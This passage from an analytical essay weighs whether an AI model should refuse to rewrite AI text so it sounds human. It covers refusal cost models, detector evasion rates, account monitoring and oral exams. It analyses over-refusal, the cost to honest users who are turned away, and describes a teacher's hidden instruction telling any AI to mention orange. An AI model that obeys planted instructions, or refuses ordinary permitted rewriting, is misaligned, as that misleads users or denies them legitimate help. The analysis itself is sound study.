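where *p* is the share of requests meant to deceive, *s* the share of those deceptions that a refusal stops, *h* the harm of each one and *c* the cost of refusing an honest user. The table compares three settings, with 1,000 requests in each. All the values of *p* and *s* are illustrative.

| Setting | *p* | *s* | Deceptions stopped | Honest users refused | *h* must exceed |
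|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 0.3 | 0.05 | 15 | 700 | 47 × *c* |
| School product, homework | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 400 | 6.7 × *c* |
| School product, supervised exam | 0.6 | 0.9 | 540 | 400 | 0.74 × *c* |

With these numbers, a general assistant should refuse only if one deception is at least as bad as 47 lost edits. A dishonest paragraph about a bicycle workshop is probably not that bad, but deception in a nursing assessment might be.

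The school product does better partly because *p* is higher. If a teacher has switched rewriting off for an assignment, most students who ask for it are trying to break a rule, and refusing the others denies them little that the course allowed. But the difference between homework and the exam is entirely due to *s*, because a student at home can open another assistant and the locked browser in an exam room prevents that. A school that buys a strict assistant for homework may therefore prevent much less misrepresentation than it expects.

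Surveys offer only a rough guide to *p*. According to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026), 12% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates said they had included AI-generated text in assessed work, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Some of them presumably had permission. But students who ask for AI text to be rewritten to sound human are probably more likely than the average student to be hiding that they used AI, so *p* could be well above 12% among them.

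*s* is easy to overestimate because refusing a rewrite doesn't necessarily stop the deception. Suppose an assistant refuses 100 students who plan to hand in AI essays as their own. Eighty get the rewrite elsewhere, five give up and write the essay themselves, and 15 hand in the stiff original. If teachers catch five of those 15 because the prose sounds like a chatbot's, the refusal has stopped ten deceptions, five by students writing their own essays and five by teachers catching them, so *s* is 10%. The other ten who hand in the original still misrepresent authorship, as they would have with the rewrite.

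### Where else a user can get the rewrite

If an assistant refuses to rewrite a text, the user can turn to many other tools. *Triospect* (2026), a paper on a new detection method, lists 16 commercial humanizers. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes many TikTok and YouTube videos, some labelled as ads, that show high school and college students how to use such tools. Even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium versions, because detectors sometimes flag work they wrote themselves.

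The number of humanizer tools and what people pay for them suggest strong demand, but they don't show how many people would switch to one after a refusal. Sellers' user counts are poor evidence because sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

Some students already have Grammarly installed, which began 17 years ago as a kind of advanced spell-checker. It can now write text from scratch, humanize it, and find and replace phrases that might set off a detector, according to the Oman Observer. If ChatGPT or Claude refuses to rewrite a text, students who use Grammarly every day can do it there with a few clicks.

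Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can refuse a request or close an account over it. Wang and colleagues tested one with 12 billion parameters that its developer had built for humanizing. On passages from US federal agencies, it changed or dropped a number, name or quoted span in 12–19% of cases. That rate is lower than the commercial tools' rate, although those tools worked on different texts.

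General-purpose open models can be much worse at making AI text pass as human writing. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a very small one rewrote 400 ChatGPT answers. After a light rewrite, every detector tested distinguished the answers from human writing at least as well as before, apparently because the model had added its own patterns. A heavier rewrite moved the detectors' scores towards the uncertain middle, but not clearly into the human range.

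People can also rewrite text by hand, which is free and which no provider can prevent, but it takes time. Jacobs describes a student who spent hours rephrasing sentences that a detector had flagged, even though the student had written every line. A student who used AI to save time would lose much of that time by doing the same. She might also learn more about the subject than she would from an instant rewrite.

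All this suggests that *s* is low for a general assistant but not zero. A determined student will find another tool within minutes, but one who asks on impulse may not bother, particularly if the alternative costs money or she has never heard of humanizers. A provider could study this by refusing such requests from a random sample of accounts and counting how many users reworded the request or gave up. But it couldn't tell whether those who gave up wrote their own essay or went to a competitor.

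Users who switch to a commercial humanizer after a refusal may end up worse off, because these tools often alter details. Few are likely to ask an applicant for real facts about the workshop or mention an employer's rules. The assistant's provider also can no longer see what those users do next.

### How well detectors spot rewritten text

A refusal leaves a dishonest user with the original AI text. It prevents the deception only if the reader would have recognized the original as AI-written but not the rewrite.

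The best detectors are now very good at recognizing unaltered AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, including research abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles, and neither made a mistake. With samples of that size, the true error rates could still be as high as about 1.5%. Jabarian and Imas had similar results a year earlier, with Pangram missing at most 2% of AI passages in any genre and GPTZero at most 7%.

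The best detectors therefore do work on unaltered text, though the older claim that detectors don't work is still common. The Straits Times' *Grappling with homework scams, US universities shun AI detectors* quotes Cornell University's view that detection is unlikely to provide a workable solution. That view is better supported for humanized text, where test results vary widely.

| Test | Detector | AI texts missed before humanizing | AI texts missed after |
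|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.AI | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 14–19% | over 96% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 38–44% | about 96% |

Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through one commercial humanizer. The ranges in the table run from the best to the worst combination of genre and source model. The humanizer barely reduced Pangram's performance, while GPTZero missed more than half of the passages in most combinations.

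Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer on 642 abstracts of academic papers and AI rewrites of them. Their miss rates before humanizing look higher partly because many of the texts were human abstracts that Gemini had only edited. When Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram missed less than 3%. After humanizing, both detectors missed nearly everything.

Humanizing the text thus seems to have barely affected Pangram in one test and made it almost useless in the other. The tests were a year apart and used different humanizers and kinds of text, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. Each test used only one humanizer. Karr and colleagues tested published abstracts rather than student essays, and didn't check whether the humanized versions still made scientific sense. Jabarian and Imas said they expected their results to change.

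Wang and colleagues add a more recent comparison, based on a public leaderboard from October 2026. Seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers, giving each text a probability of being human-written. The humanizer that had evaded both detectors in the abstracts test averaged only 0.13, so its output was mostly detected as AI text. Nine of the other ten averaged at least 0.60, and the highest reached 0.96.

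Rewriting can defeat even good detectors, but how often it does varies by tool, by text and from month to month. A low score on a text that might have been humanized is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) similarly recommends treating any detector's results as a reference, not as decisive.

Ordinary assistants seem to be much less effective than specialized tools at getting text past a detector. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to write the new abstracts in natural prose, and Pangram still caught nearly all of them. If that holds for essays, a student whose school uses Pangram gets little protection from asking an assistant to "make this sound more human", so she loses little if it refuses. Other companies sell the humanizers that might protect her.

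An ordinary rewrite could make more difference to a teacher who uses no detector but notices phrases like "stands as a testament to". But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that these frequent users spot AI text accurately, even after it has been paraphrased or humanized. A majority vote of five of them misclassified only one of 300 articles. Teachers who seldom use AI are probably easier to deceive, so a refusal is most likely to expose a cheat when the reader is one of them.

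Relying on detector scores can also reward the wrong students. Pangram and GPTZero often flag human writing that Gemini has polished, so a student who has an assistant improve her own draft, as some courses allow, would be far more likely to be accused than one who generates an essay and pays for a humanizer that evades detection.

### What providers can see across an account

A provider can notice patterns in an account that its model can't detect from one chat, such as 300 humanized essays in a week. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of its products, and the company can warn users, slow down or limit their access, or close their accounts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automatic detection and user reports.

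Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of its generative AI. Its published examples include fraud, scams and "other deceptive actions", but not coursework or authorship. After repeated violations, Google may restrict a person's use of its AI products or their entire Google account, though they can appeal. Losing years of e-mail and files over an essay would be a much harsher penalty than most universities would impose for a first offence.

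Besides a flood of essays, accounts might show other signs of misuse:

- A business sends thousands of texts through the same instruction, which suggests that it is reselling the rewrites.
- Someone asks for 200 enthusiastic reviews of the same bicycle shop, each from a different customer.
- Many new accounts submit nearly identical text.

Anthropic's policy explicitly covers some of these. It bans fake reviews and the use of several accounts to avoid detection or to submit similar inputs that break its other rules. Closing one reseller's account could stop many more deceptions than refusing one student's request.

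But such patterns can be innocent. A freelance editor might polish essays for 40 clients whose universities all allow it, and an advertising agency might use the same instruction to rewrite thousands of product descriptions. The provider would need to ask what the texts were for before closing the account. A business can often support its answer with evidence, such as contracts or its public website, unlike a student asking for one paragraph.

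A provider can learn much less about the four requesters from account data. The applicant's account might show ten letters in a month, and the marketer's a newsletter every week. The account of the student whose course bans AI might show one essay a fortnight, but so might that of a student whose course allows it. To tell them apart, a provider would have to find out which course each was taking and read its rules. Few users would want their chats scrutinized that closely to catch a dishonest essay.

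Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers breaches of several sets of rules, including rules about which countries may use Claude, and doesn't show whether any of the bans were for misrepresenting authorship. Google's examples also don't show whether it has ever restricted an account for that reason. Providers may have done so, but outsiders can't tell from this evidence how much effect the ban on submitting undisclosed AI work has in practice.

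### What schools and employers can check

The people who receive a text know their own rules and usually know who sent it. They can also check whether the sender understands the text, whichever tool the sender used.

Many schools began by buying detectors. The Markup (2025) reports that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, has more than 16,000 institutional customers with over 71 million students in total. One Californian community college paid it $47,000 that year. But The Straits Times reports that by October 2026, a growing number of universities, including Yale and Cornell, had banned or discouraged staff from relying on AI detectors as the main evidence of cheating.

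Some teachers have set traps to catch AI use. Timothy Paustian, who teaches bacteriology at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, hid an instruction in an assignment telling any AI to mention the colour orange. It caught 60 of 350 students, or 17%. The real share using AI was probably higher, since students who read the chatbot's answer carefully could have removed the mention of orange. The trap no longer works well, because current models ignore such instructions and students look out for them. Paustian has mostly given up on traditional writing assignments in lower-level classes.

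A teacher can check a document's version history to see whether an essay grew over several days or appeared all at once. Grammarly sells teachers a tool that analyses these histories, even though it also sells students the humanizer. Other software monitors students as they type. The University of Baltimore's writing programme recommended one such app to its instructors after a surge of suspicious essays, according to *These teachers fight AI cheating* (Tiku, 2026).

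Such records help wrongly flagged students most, because they already have a real history to show. The records are less reliable for catching cheats. The Oman Observer story describes programs that type AI text into a document at human speed and add fake typos and deletions. A natural-looking history therefore no longer proves that a student wrote the text, though some students won't take the extra step of faking one.

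A humanizer can't help a student explain her essay in an oral exam. *Perfect homework, blank stares* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering at Cornell, now has students defend their work aloud to an instructor. At the University of Pennsylvania, Emily Hammer pairs written papers with oral exams. She forbids AI in all writing assignments and tells her students that she can't enforce the ban, but that those who haven't written their own papers are likely to find the oral exam very stressful.

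These reports show that oral exams are spreading and that the teachers who use them trust them, but they don't compare cheating before and after the exams were introduced. There is still good reason to expect some effect, because an oral exam tests what the essay was meant to test. A student could have AI write the paper and then study it until she could defend it, but by then she would know the material. She would still have broken the rule, and she wouldn't have practised writing.

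The main obstacle is time. Questioning each of Paustian's 350 students for ten minutes would take 58 hours per assignment. A teacher could instead question a random tenth of the class each time. A student who handed in ten AI essays would then have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of having to defend at least one of them. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, has tried having an AI system conduct the oral exam instead.

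Oral exams can also be unfair. A second-language student who writes well may struggle to answer quickly in English, and a nervous student may seem to be hiding something. Teachers could reduce this problem by giving students time to prepare and asking about the argument rather than the wording.

Teachers can also set work that is harder to hand over to a chatbot. Bruce Lenthall, who runs the University of Pennsylvania's teaching centre, describes a "massive shift" towards assessing students in person, in writing and aloud. Students who write an essay by hand in a supervised room have very little opportunity to have an assistant humanize AI text. They also have less time to research, think and revise, and learning to revise is one of the main reasons to set essays. Paustian may replace some of his assignments with video debates, but points out that students could read out an AI script.

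Employers can do the same check more easily. A recruiter who wonders about the bicycle letter can ask the applicant how to change a brake cable. If the applicant can explain it, the recruiter has learned what matters for the job, whoever worded the letter. An employer that needs good writers can ask applicants to write a short piece at the interview.

Unlike these checks, a refusal requires nothing from the school, and it comes before the student hands in the essay, when she can still change her mind. But it stops only one company's assistant from helping, while an oral exam works against any humanizer and against help from a relative.

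### Is a refusal worth something as a signal?

A refusal may be worthwhile even if it stops hardly anyone, because users can learn from it that passing off AI text as their own is wrong. A student who has never read OpenAI's terms might assume nobody minds if ChatGPT readily rewrites an AI-written essay for her. If it declined, she might reconsider submitting that essay, or the next one, as her own work.

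This is different from the argument about complicity, which concerns the helper's own conduct. A signal matters for its effect on other people, so it belongs in the calculation. Let *v* be the average value of the message that each refusal sends. Refusing is then better when

*p* × *s* × *h* + *v* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Adding *v* matters most when nearly everyone who sends a particular request is dishonest. The earlier example put *p* at about 0.96 for the message "My course bans AI and I must hide that I used it". If all those students found another tool, *s* would be zero, but even a very weak signal would make a refusal worthwhile, because *v* would only need to be more than 4% of *c*.

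For "make this sound more human", *v* has to be much larger. If a deception is ten times as bad as a lost edit, then with the general assistant's numbers from the table, the message would have to be worth more than half a lost edit every time. Its value might even be negative, because an applicant who asks for better English and is refused learns that the assistant suspects them of something, and perhaps that second-language writers should not disclose their use of AI.

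The signal is also weaker when a company contradicts it elsewhere. Grammarly advises students to cite each use of AI in a paper, but in a TikTok post it tells them to "Detect AI text" and choose edits that "feel true to you". Students are likely to remember the ad better than the advice. A provider has a similar problem if it forbids misrepresenting authorship deep in its terms but never mentions the rule in the product.

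An assistant can inform users about disclosure without refusing to help. A student who doesn't know the rule learns about as much from a one-sentence reminder as from a refusal, and an applicant who gets the reminder still gets a letter. For people who don't know the rule, refusing therefore adds very little as a signal. But a student who has just explained that her course bans AI already knows the rule. If the assistant reminded her of it and then rewrote her text anyway, she would learn only that the assistant doesn't take the rule seriously.
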